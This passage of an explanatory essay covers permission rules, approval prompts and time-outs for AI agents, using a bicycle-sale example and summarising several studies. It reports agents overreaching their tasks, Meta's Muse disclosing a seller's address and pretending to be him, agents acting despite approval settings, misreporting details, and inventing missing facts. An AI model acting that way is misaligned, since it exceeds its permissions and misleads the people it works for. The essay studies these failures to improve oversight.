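More reasoning did not reduce overreach overall, and neither did skill at the task. Three of the four models finished about 95% of their tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs contained overreach. A user who checks only that the task is done will therefore miss most of the overreach.

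Ordinary pressures caused more trouble than attacks. They included an approved route that took more steps than a shortcut, a large volume of text that obscured a limit set earlier, and a person without authority who made an unauthorised action sound reasonable or urgent. Ana's agent could meet all three in one evening. For example, a buyer might write "she won't mind, just give me the address so I can set off", which puts pressure on the agent but isn't a technical attack.

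Consulting the user was associated with the clearest reduction in overreach. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type, the odds of overreach were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked the user before finishing. Agents did this in about a third of runs, from 8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 46% for Claude Sonnet 5. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, since a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also unusually strict, and a real user might approve requests that it refused.

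Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that tempt agents to overstep, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday errands. They also counted only the actions on each task's list, so they may have missed others. Each run was limited to five minutes, too short to show what happens to an instruction over a six-hour flight.

### From request to decision

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a working prototype of an enforcement layer. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, so every request has to pass through it. For Ana's agent it would work like this:

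1. The agent connects to the marketplace and receives a list of tools, such as "send message", "issue refund" and "delete listing". Each comes with a description and the inputs it needs.
2. A classifier, itself a language model, reads these descriptions and labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending money, sending information, deleting something or reading private data. The proxy stores the labels.
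3. The agent requests a tool, say "issue refund", which pays the buyer and emails him a receipt.
4. The proxy finds all the rules that match the tool's labels and applies the strictest. If Ana allows sending but wants to be asked about spending, the refund needs her approval.
5. The proxy passes the request on, blocks it, or holds it until Ana decides.

If no rule matches, or the classifier fails or reports low confidence, the proxy asks the user.

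Labelling tools by consequence lets people write rules without knowing any tool names. "Never delete anything" covers a mail program, a calendar and a marketplace, including tools that the agent discovers during a task. But the rule then depends on accurate labels. Yan compared a classifier's labels for 120 tools with labels from three people. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions, the classifier identified the main action correctly for 90%, but the complete set of actions for only 69%.

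Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped little because the classifier was usually confident when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, although the classifier gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels across repeated runs.

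The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate might be lower on an ordinary set. Misleading tool descriptions, which Yan did not test, could raise it. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. Developers of a marketplace app with a dozen tools can avoid the problem by labeling the tools by hand, but this is much harder for a general assistant that connects to hundreds of services.

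Labels also describe a tool rather than a particular use of it. "Accept offer" has the same label at $390 and $310, so a rule about consequences cannot enforce Ana's minimum. She needs a rule that also checks the price in the request. Yan mentions Progent, an existing system whose rules cover both a tool and its inputs.

### Three ways to give permission

Yan also tested how people use such rules. The 113 participants all lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. They supervised an agent through one simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The agent attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

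One group approved or denied every action. In the second, an automated reviewer let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan had assigned the actions to categories in advance, so classifier errors could not affect the results.

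| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. The rules reduced prompts, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time.

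The rules had little effect because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "allow" rules let 15 run automatically. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133, so they had manually approved most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

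The same was true in the other groups. The automated reviewer had sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Across the study, people approved 371 of the 386 overreach actions that ran. This makes Zhang and colleagues' result on consultation look less reassuring, because their simulated user refused every such request.

### Why "ask" protected so little

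Part of the difference between the groups arises because participants who chose "never" for private data received no prompts about it, which left more permissive participants to answer them. But this cannot explain the whole gap. If the rule writers had let through overreach at the same rate as people asked to approve every action, about 99 of their 245 overreach actions would have run, whereas 148 actually did. Yan's data do not show why. Perhaps people who have just written "ask me first" feel they have already been careful and take the prompt as a sign that the system is working. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

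Approving an action outside the task can be reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance once the agent suggests it. "Overreach blocked" therefore measures how closely the agent stayed within the task, which can differ from what people wanted. Still, some approvals went against preferences that participants had stated minutes earlier, when Yan asked them about similar actions before the simulated day. Participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that matched an earlier answer of "never".

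Approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them, is a common explanation for careless approvals. Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic links to approval fatigue. Those approvals were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Fatigue also doesn't explain Yan's results well, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Fatigue may matter more over months of use than in an experiment that took about 11 minutes.

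Both of the private-data actions were overreach, so participants could have chosen "never" in advance and blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of 35 did, and 23 chose "ask", though they did not know which actions were coming. A fixed rule was harder to get right for spending, sending and deleting, because each category mixed required actions with overreach. For example, "never spend money" would have blocked the unnecessary lounge pass but also the required ride to the airport.

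Yan suggests that an interface should show people, before they choose "ask", which actions the agent would check with them about and roughly how often. It could also turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If someone keeps approving messages to one person, the agent could offer to message that person without asking and still ask before messaging anyone else.

Nobody's money or mail was at stake in the experiment, and a single scripted day cannot show how people would revise their rules over time. Assignment was only partly random because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 rule writers among 94 people. The study shows that these four broad rules worked poorly, but the three designs differed in several ways at once, so it does not show that writing rules is itself the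 problem. A rule such as "never pay more than $40" might have worked better.

### What existing permission systems offer

More precise rules exist, mostly in research prototypes. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. They compared how a user states a rule, how the system makes the rule enforceable, and how it detects violations. In some systems the user writes an ordinary sentence. Others offer options such as "always", "once" and "never", and a few accept structured rules or program code.

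The easiest rules to write leave the most to interpretation. If Ana types "don't sell it too cheaply", a model has to turn "too cheaply" into a number. If it wrongly chooses $300, the software will reliably enforce that limit, and she may never notice the error. A form with a minimum-price field avoids this, but someone has to design a form specifically for selling things.

Michael and Roesner identify three aims in this research: little work for the user, rules with a formally precise meaning, and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same request. Each aim shaped more than half of the systems, but no system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which Ana would need to do to raise her minimum from the departure gate.

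In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. These tended either to interrupt the user often or to rely on automated review that the user could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even after they had set a permission to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there freely, although it needed permission to do so in the ordinary chat. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw access to a folder during a session once they had granted it. These products change often, so some of these findings may be out of date, but it is still safer to test what a setting does before relying on its name.

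### Ana's permission rules

Ana can turn her hard limits and price thresholds into rules quite easily. Each rule has one version for the afternoon and another for the flight, when the agent can't ask her.

| The agent requests to | Afternoon | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Message buyers about the bicycle | Allow | Allow |
| Accept $375 or more | Allow | Allow |
| Accept at least $340 but less than $375 | Ask | Allow |
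| Accept at least $320 but less than $340 | Ask | Block |
| Accept less than $320 | Block | Block |
| Accept a part-exchange | Ask | Block |
| Release the address before the buyer has paid | Block | Block |
| Spend money, or delete messages or the listing | Block | Block |
| Read her email, contacts or bank account | Block | Block |

The last two rows don't hinder the sale, because selling a bicycle requires none of those actions. She could have chosen "ask" to be safe, but people who are asked easily end up answering "yes", as Yan's participants did.

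The software can enforce the $320 minimum even if the app hides that number from the model. The app can also hide Ana's address from the model and send it to the buyer itself once the marketplace confirms his payment. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the address would be weaker, since the agent could still reveal the location by writing "the blue house opposite the library".

The first row is the weak point because the agent could write "it's yours for $310" without using the tool for accepting offers, and the buyer would reasonably think they had a deal. The app can reduce this risk by telling buyers that only an acceptance through the official button counts, but a buyer might still be annoyed.

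An agent can do a lot through messages alone, as a sale in Toronto in September 2026 shows. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about this, and the buyer left after waiting about 20 minutes.

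Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he had never given Muse permission to share it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he blamed the disclosure on a standing setting for Marketplace messages. Soon after the incident, Sood wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one it already had.

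If the setting was the cause, the permission was too broad, because answering a question about a keyboard, giving out an address and claiming to be at home are all messages. Meta checks what leaves Muse's virtual machine against existing policies, according to SiliconANGLE, but that check can't be narrower than the policies themselves. Ana's separate rule for the address would have covered the most serious part of Robb's case if the model had no other copy of the address.

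### What the rules leave out

Much of Ana's standing policy does not fit into rules like these, the clearest example being "Sell for as much as you can." Permissions can block a bad sale without making the agent look for a good one, so an agent that ignored every buyer all evening would break no rule in the table.

Software can handle more of the bargaining if offers come in a fixed format. With separate fields for the price and the collection day, it could add Ana's $20 for a weekend collection and compare the totals. It could also block any offer below the price her concession schedule sets for that hour, or delay an acceptance until other active buyers have had their ten minutes. If the terms are in free text, a model has to interpret them first.

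Her rules on honesty and privacy are even harder to enforce. The marketplace can count the buyers who have written, so it could catch "another buyer has offered $390" when there is only one. But "I've had a lot of interest" might be a lie, an exaggeration or a fair description of forty people viewing the listing. Blocking the word "flight" would not stop the agent from writing "she can't reply before midnight", which reveals nearly as much. No simple rule can check whether a message is friendly but firm.

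Permission rules also miss many situations that the user didn't foresee. Yan's proxy prompts the user when no rule covers a tool, but many surprises involve tools that Ana has already allowed. If a buyer wants to ride the bicycle around the block before paying, the agent can agree in an ordinary message, and no rule would make the software stop it. Ana can add a rule about handing over the bicycle if she thinks of it, but for most such cases she still depends on the model's judgement.

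She can at least reduce the number of "ask" rules before the afternoon starts. If she already knows she would turn down a part-exchange, she can set that rule to "block", which avoids an interruption and the risk of being talked into accepting. She can block offers from $320 to $340 for the same reasons, if she is sure she would rather wait until tomorrow.

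## Deciding when the agent asks and what it does without an answer

Ana can't turn every "ask" rule into "allow" or "block". In the afternoon she still wants to see any offer from $340 up to $375, so when a buyer offers $350, the software holds the agent's acceptance and sends her a question. Her rule doesn't set how long the agent should wait, or what it should do if she is in a meeting and never answers. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California learned that a transfer of control can go badly wrong both when the agent hands a decision over and when it takes one back.

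### The agents that cancelled meetings

Electric Elves gave each of its ten users, all members of one research group, a proxy agent called Friday. Friday could reschedule a meeting when its user was late, volunteer the user for a presentation and order lunch. It tracked the user's location and sent questions to a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. Its hardest regular task was judging whether the user would reach a meeting on time and, if not, deciding what to tell the other attendees.

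The first version of Friday learned from its users when to ask. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial in which each user's Friday agent suggested what to do about a meeting and asked whether it could make such decisions alone in future. It learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. One user's agent stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and he gave it full autonomy. Another user's agent kept making mistakes, and that user gave it no autonomy.

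Trouble began when the rules told a Friday to ask and its user didn't answer. The agent waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room, not knowing whether to start. The developers added a time-out, so that after five minutes of silence the agent decided alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list the failures that followed:

- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
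- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- The same agent volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.
- Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

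The time-out limited how long the agent waited, but the limit was the same however bad the agent's own decision might be and wherever the user was. On average, people took five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If reply times vary as Scerri and colleagues assume, about 63% of answers from a workstation arrive within a five-minute limit, compared with 8% of those from a handheld and almost none about presentations. So when users were away from their desks, the time-out nearly always returned the decision to the agent, even though its own rules required it to ask.

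### What the decision to wait depends on

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation that has four inputs. The first is the quality of each party's decision, meaning its expected benefit after allowing for mistakes. The others are the probability that the user replies at any given moment, the harm caused by waiting, and the actions that allow more time for a decision. One such action is delaying the meeting by 15 minutes, though each delay annoys the other participants.

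The agent then compares whole strategies. It can act at once, ask and wait indefinitely, ask for a while and then act, or ask, buy time, ask again and then act. The value of asking for T minutes and then acting is:

value(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent − W(T)]

Q_user and Q_agent are the values of the user's decision and the agent's decision, W(t) is the cost of having waited t minutes, and p(t) describes how likely a reply is at minute t. The first part adds up the replies that arrive in time, each counted as the value of the user's decision minus the cost of the wait. The second part covers the cases in which no reply comes and the agent must decide.

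Suppose Ana's answer to a buyer's offer is worth $50 to her on average, compared with losing the buyer, and the agent's is worth $30. Hers is worth more because she knows things the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague may also want the bicycle. Her reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, so her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long the agent has waited. Waiting t minutes costs 0.025t² dollars because the buyer grows more likely to go elsewhere. The cost is $2.50 after 10 minutes, $10 after 20 and $40 after 40.

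If the agent acts at once, Ana can expect $30. If it waits without limit, she gets her own better decision, but waiting costs $20 on average, so she can again expect $30. If it asks, waits up to 20 minutes for a reply, and then acts if none comes, she can expect $37.36. Replies within 20 minutes contribute $30.00 of that. In the remaining 37% of cases, the agent makes its $30 decision after a wait that costs $10, which contributes the other $7.36. The chance to ask is therefore worth $7.36 to her, and if the interruption would cost her more than that, the agent should act without asking.

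Twenty minutes is also the best possible limit here. To see why, consider whether to wait one more minute. With an average reply time of 20 minutes, the reply rate is 1/20 per minute, and a reply improves the decision by $20. The next minute therefore brings an expected gain of $1. The cost of waiting rises by 0.05t dollars per minute, which is less than $1 before minute 20 and more than $1 after it. In general, the agent should keep waiting as long as

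reply rate × (Q_user − Q_agent) > the cost of waiting a little longer.

The same rule gives very different limits depending on how quickly the user replies. The table compares the average reply times from Electric Elves, for a workstation and a handheld, with Ana's 20 minutes, and keeps everything else the same.

| Average reply time | Best time-out | Chance of a reply in time | Value with that time-out | Value of waiting without limit |
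|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80 minutes | almost 100% | $48.75 | $48.75 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 63% | $37.36 | $30.00 |
| 60 minutes | about 7 minutes | 11% | $31.07 | −$130.00 |

An agent should be willing to wait longer for a reply from a user who usually answers quickly, although it will rarely have to. With a slow user, it should stop waiting early, and asking is only slightly better than acting immediately. Ana's reply rate is zero during her flight, so the best time-out is zero.

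Ana needs only rough figures, because a limit of 10 or 30 minutes would still give her about $36 or $37. An app could estimate her reply rate from her past answers, but it would have to guess at the gap between her decisions and the agent's. The exponential assumption also overstates the value of waiting. Fifteen minutes of silence suggests that Ana is in a meeting, so her reply rate has probably dropped and the agent should stop waiting sooner.

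How the cost of waiting changes over time matters as much as its size. If each minute cost a flat 50 cents, the agent should leave the decision with Ana for as long as she takes. At a flat $2 a minute, it shouldn't ask at all. Scerri and colleagues show more generally that, once an agent has rightly handed over a decision, it has reason to take it back only if the cost of waiting accelerates or the user becomes less likely to reply.

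Higher stakes can be a reason for an agent to ask less often. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping a user's coworkers waiting, the number of situations in which a Friday agent asked first rose and then fell. The agent decided alone when the penalty was low because its mistakes did little damage, and it asked less often when the penalty was high because it could not risk a slow answer.

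### Buying time

At minute 20, Ana's agent could also ask the buyer, "Can you give me ten more minutes?" In the model of Scerri and colleagues, a successful request lowers the cost per minute of waiting to an earlier level. Ana doesn't recover the $10 she has already lost, but the buyer is now about as patient as he was at minute 10, so the next minute costs 50 cents instead of $1. After another ten minutes, the cost is back to $1 a minute, and the agent should act.

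Ana has a 39% chance of replying in those ten minutes. Her reply would improve the decision by $20, so that chance is worth $7.87. Subtracting the $5.74 expected cost of the extra wait leaves about $2.13, and the agent should ask for the extension only if asking costs less than that. If the buyer wants $5 off the price in exchange for waiting, the agent should decide now.

Waiting longer for an answer helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply. It helps little if the user will probably reply quickly anyway, or is on an aeroplane and won't reply in either case. Repeated requests for more time usually become more disruptive, as they did for the colleagues who received almost 50 postponements. The later Fridays penalised each further delay more than the last and could not postpone a meeting more than three times.

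### Constraints and results

The users of Electric Elves also wanted guarantees that the agent could not override. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required the agent to ask in particular situations, such as when they were in their offices at meeting time, because they knew they would always answer there. The software then chose the best strategy the constraints allowed. If the constraints ruled out every action in some situation, the software had to keep the agent out of it. During the flight, Ana's agent can neither accept a part-exchange nor ask her about one, so it should not invite buyers to propose one.

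With the new method, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some people also adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

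### Simpler rules for asking

Few designers will want to estimate, for every question, how likely the user is to reply and how much harm a delay would do. A well-known alternative considers only how likely the user is to want the action. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the reader wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

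The method assigns a value to each combination of what the agent does and what the user wants. For an offer to Ana, the values might be:

| The agent | If Ana would want the sale | If she would not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | +$30 | −$40 |
| Asks first | +$20 | −$5 |
| Does nothing | $0 | $0 |

If p is the probability that Ana would want the sale, accepting is worth 70p − 40 dollars and asking is worth 25p − 5. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 20%, and accepting beats asking when p is above 78%, so the agent should ask when p is between the two. If Ana is in a meeting and any interruption costs her another $5, the range shrinks to between 40% and 67%.

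LookOut waited longer for an answer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help, or when it detected a sound like "hmmm". If no answer came, it withdrew with an apologetic gesture, which did no harm because the user could still open the calendar by hand. Scerri and colleagues point out that the method doesn't allow for a late or missing reply, and that the best choice can change once waiting does enough harm. For Ana, asking is worth $20 only if she answers before the buyer leaves.

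An agent can also ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. This is easy to build, but it doesn't account for the stakes. Ana wouldn't want a message if her agent were only 60% sure whether to describe the frame as navy or dark blue, but she would want one if it were 95% sure that a cheque was genuine.

Another common rule is to ask before doing anything irreversible. This catches serious mistakes, but every sale is hard to undo, so Ana would have to approve all of them, including one at $390. Michael and Roesner also warn that frequent questions risk approval fatigue, and participants in Yan's study approved most of the overreach that their own "ask" rules had caught. Doing nothing can be just as irreversible, because a buyer who gives up and buys another bicycle won't come back.

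*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that sends a decision to a person if the chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The rule does not depend on whether the person is awake. It would serve Ana reasonably well in the afternoon, but in the evening it would stop the sale as soon as a buyer made a good offer.

A simple time-out can be enough when circumstances hardly change from one decision to the next. Electric Elves also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and a person or an agent had to decide when to close the bidding. Delay did similar harm each time, and bids followed similar patterns. Scerri and colleagues tested three lines of code that left the decision with a person for a while and then let the agent take it. For three past auctions, the resulting closing times were within hours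 of those chosen by the full calculation.

### Whether language models know when to ask

Software can apply Ana's price rules, but often the model itself has to notice that it should ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question.

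Every model asked less often when it had to do the task than when it judged the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. The experiment can't show why, because the task version also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission. But real users don't usually mention permission either. If Ana asks her agent whether it would check with her before accepting a part-exchange, a "yes" is weak evidence that it will.

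The models did respond appropriately to some factors. All of them became far less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action, and somewhat less likely when it couldn't be undone. Higher stakes reduced the likelihood of acting by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. The comparisons for reversibility and stakes are rough, since 13 of the 24 pairs of scenarios behind them also differed in some other way.

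High agreement with human judges doesn't prove much here. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that matched the majority view of three computer science students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail. With such a rule, the agent might ask Ana about a message containing "delete" but not about a buyer who wants to take the bicycle away overnight.

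The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy settled the case. They chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time, and all their errors were unnecessary questions. An instruction like "Ask me about offers from $340 up to $375" is therefore much safer than "ask me if you're unsure".

Without such a rule, models often guess. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which agents invented missing details rather than asking for them, and in which ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. If the buyer wants a collection time and Ana's policy doesn't contain one, her agent might make one up.

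Models also tend to ask late, when an answer may be less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the work. In the tests with the clearest results, agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the work had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance was 50% if they learned it after 30% of the work and 40% if they never did. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. The pattern was less regular in a set of programming tasks, where even a late answer about the goal helped. In a set of office tasks, the timing of answers about the goal had no clear effect.

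In 300 other sessions, the models could decide for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, typically 40% to 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Ana's agent should ask about what she wants, such as whether a quick sale matters more than the last $20, in the consultation before the sale starts. Users in Pan and colleagues' study got half of their benefit from that consultation. Questions about a particular buyer have to wait until he appears.

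### Asking early and taking questions back

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the action awaiting approval, gives the agent an estimated waiting time and lets it do other things until the answer comes. Ana's agent can keep answering the buyer's questions about the brakes while she considers his $350 offer.

Whether an agent has other work to do can affect when it should ask. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can search for a missing fact, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or get on with other work. They prove that a busy agent can do better to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for a reply, whereas a search would delay that work. An agent with nothing else to do may do better to search first.

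They also show the benefit of letting agents withdraw questions. Suppose Ana's agent asks whether Thursday collection is possible, then finds the answer in the notes she wrote for the sale. It should withdraw the question before she spends time on it. It should also withdraw a question about the buyer's $350 offer if he raises it to $380, which the agent may accept without asking. Because withdrawal makes asking early less risky, it can increase the number of questions a person answers while still reducing the total burden. The number of questions is therefore a poor way to judge an agent.

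Ana may have other agents competing for her attention, perhaps one booking a hotel and another disputing a refund. Ranking their questions by urgency alone can put them in the wrong order. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person should answer an urgent question first when only two are waiting, but the less urgent one first when a third arrives. The urgent agent will probably find its answer in the records, while the newcomer can get its answer only from the person, so it is better to clear the queue. In simulated cases, a method that weighs how each pair of tasks delays the other reduced losses by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The method assumes, though, that each search's chance of success and how often the person is available are known.

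### What a question should contain

An agent may ask its user for permission or for information, and the two need different replies. *SemaClaw* (2026) handles them separately. Its permission requests show the tool, the details of the proposed action and the reason for it, and the user can approve, refuse or change the action. When the agent lacks information, it sends a separate question and receives the answer as data.

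Mixing the two causes confusion. In Pochampally's follow-up, the reply to every question was "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the agents acted in 117 of 120 cases. When the question offered an alternative, they acted 65% of the time, and when it was about timing, 33%. "Shall I accept $350, or would you rather I countered at $365?" has no sensible yes-or-no answer, so the interface should give each option its own button. Ana might receive this:

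> Tom offers $350 and will collect on Thursday. His last message was "350 is fair, I can pay right now."
> I suggest countering at $365 because he has raised his offer twice in ten minutes.
> Accept $350 · Counter at $365 · Refuse · Write my own reply
> If you don't answer by 3:20, I will counter at $365.

Ana can answer this from a corridor without reading the whole exchange. The software, not the agent, should fill in the price, the buyer's words and the deadline, because an agent may misreport them, as some of Pan and colleagues' agents did. Without the last line, Ana may assume that nothing will happen if she doesn't answer.

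The question box in Electric Elves showed why the agent was asking and the available options, with a tick-box for whether it should ask again in similar situations. The tick-box saves later interruptions, but the agent has to work out what counts as similar, and that kind of generalising led Tambe's Friday to cancel the director's meeting. Giving Ana an exact rule to confirm would be safer, as Yan suggests: "Accept $350 or more from any buyer until 6 p.m. without asking."

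It's less clear how much the wording of a question improves results. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though Claude asked fewer questions. But they also report that GPT-5.2's questions were more specific, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### Choosing the fallback action

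When the time-out ends without a reply, the agent needs a fallback action. Systems for businesses often default to stopping. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), for example, an approval request that times out ends in "Terminate or Hold". Stopping makes sense when the action awaiting approval is blocking a customer's bank account or restarting an industrial process. In a negotiation, however, the buyer may respond to a hold by leaving.

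| Fallback | When it suits Ana | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the offer and ask for time | The buyer is patient, or she will be back soon | He buys another bicycle |
| Make a counter-offer | The price is the only problem | He takes it as a refusal |
| Refuse politely | She would probably say no, or other buyers are waiting | She loses an offer she wanted |
| Accept | The offer is clearly good and she has allowed it in advance | She is committed to a sale she didn't want |
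| Do a smaller part of the task | Some of the decision can wait | The buyer wants a complete answer |

The last row follows Horvitz's advice that an uncertain system should do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. If a buyer offers $360 and asks to collect at seven in the morning, Ana's agent could accept the price, provided her rules allow it, and tell him that she still has to confirm the time.

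To choose among these, Ana can imagine finding out an hour later that each one was wrong. With a needless counter-offer, she may lose a few dollars or one buyer among several. If the agent accepts needlessly, she loses the bicycle and owes the buyer an apology if she tries to back out. She should therefore prefer the counter-offer unless this buyer is hard to replace. The fallback must also stay within her permission rules, because the agent gains no authority when she doesn't answer. In the afternoon, those rules let the agent counter at $365 without her approval but not accept $350.

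Improving the agent's fallback often adds more value than improving the time-out. Suppose careful instructions raise the value of the agent's own decision from $30 to $42. Ana's decision is then worth only $8 more than the agent's, so the best time-out falls from 20 minutes to 8. The expected value rises by about $6, from $37.36 to about $43.40, and the buyer waits less.

An answer may also arrive after the fallback. If Ana taps "Accept $350" at 3:25, the agent has already asked for $365 and the buyer may have agreed. *Faramesh* (2026) handles late approval by checking the action again against the current situation before carrying it out. Ana's app should do the same and tell her the offer has changed. Otherwise, she might sell for $15 less than the buyer has agreed to pay.

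If a buyer proposes a part-exchange during the flight, the agent can tell him that the seller will consider it tomorrow. This keeps the possibility open without revealing the flight.

### A counterparty who knows the time-out

So far the buyer hasn't tried to exploit Ana's silence, but he can if he knows what the agent does when she doesn't answer. Suppose her afternoon rules allowed the agent to accept any offer of at least $340 after 20 minutes without a reply. A buyer who would pay $370 could offer $340 and wait. If Ana's average reply time is 20 minutes, he has a 37% chance of getting the bicycle at that price without Ana seeing the offer. If he also knows when she has meetings, he can time the offer so that she almost certainly won't reply.

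He can get the same result by setting a deadline. If he demands an answer in five minutes, Ana has only a 22% chance of replying in time, so her agent will usually have to decide. Or he can keep sending small changes, each of which triggers a new question, until she stops reading the questions. A buyer's agent can do this with little effort and no embarrassment. It can also discover the time-out by making a few low offers and timing the replies.

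Keeping the time-out secret helps only until someone measures it, and varying it at random makes it harder to measure. A fallback that gives the buyer nothing for waiting is more effective. If the agent counters at $365 when its user doesn't answer, a buyer who offered $340 has only lost 20 minutes. The agent can also combine a buyer's changes into one question, keep the original time-out running when he revises his offer, and ignore a deadline that he has already extended once.

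A time-out can work in the user's favour when the other party knows about it. Ana's agent could tell the buyer that his offer lapses at 3:20 unless she accepts it. If he believes this and wants the bicycle today, he has a reason to make an offer she will accept quickly. Her absence then puts pressure on the buyer, as with Schelling's negotiator who is out of reach, but she must be willing to lose him if she misses the message.

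Asking for more time also reveals information. A buyer who hears "I need to check with the seller" learns that his offer is good enough to consider and that a person can still change the agent's answer. If the agent says this only about offers above $340, a buyer can find that threshold by trying several prices. Ana's agent could avoid this by waiting a few minutes before answering every offer, including those it could refuse at once, but it might lose buyers who want a quick reply.

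## Overseeing the agent while the user is away

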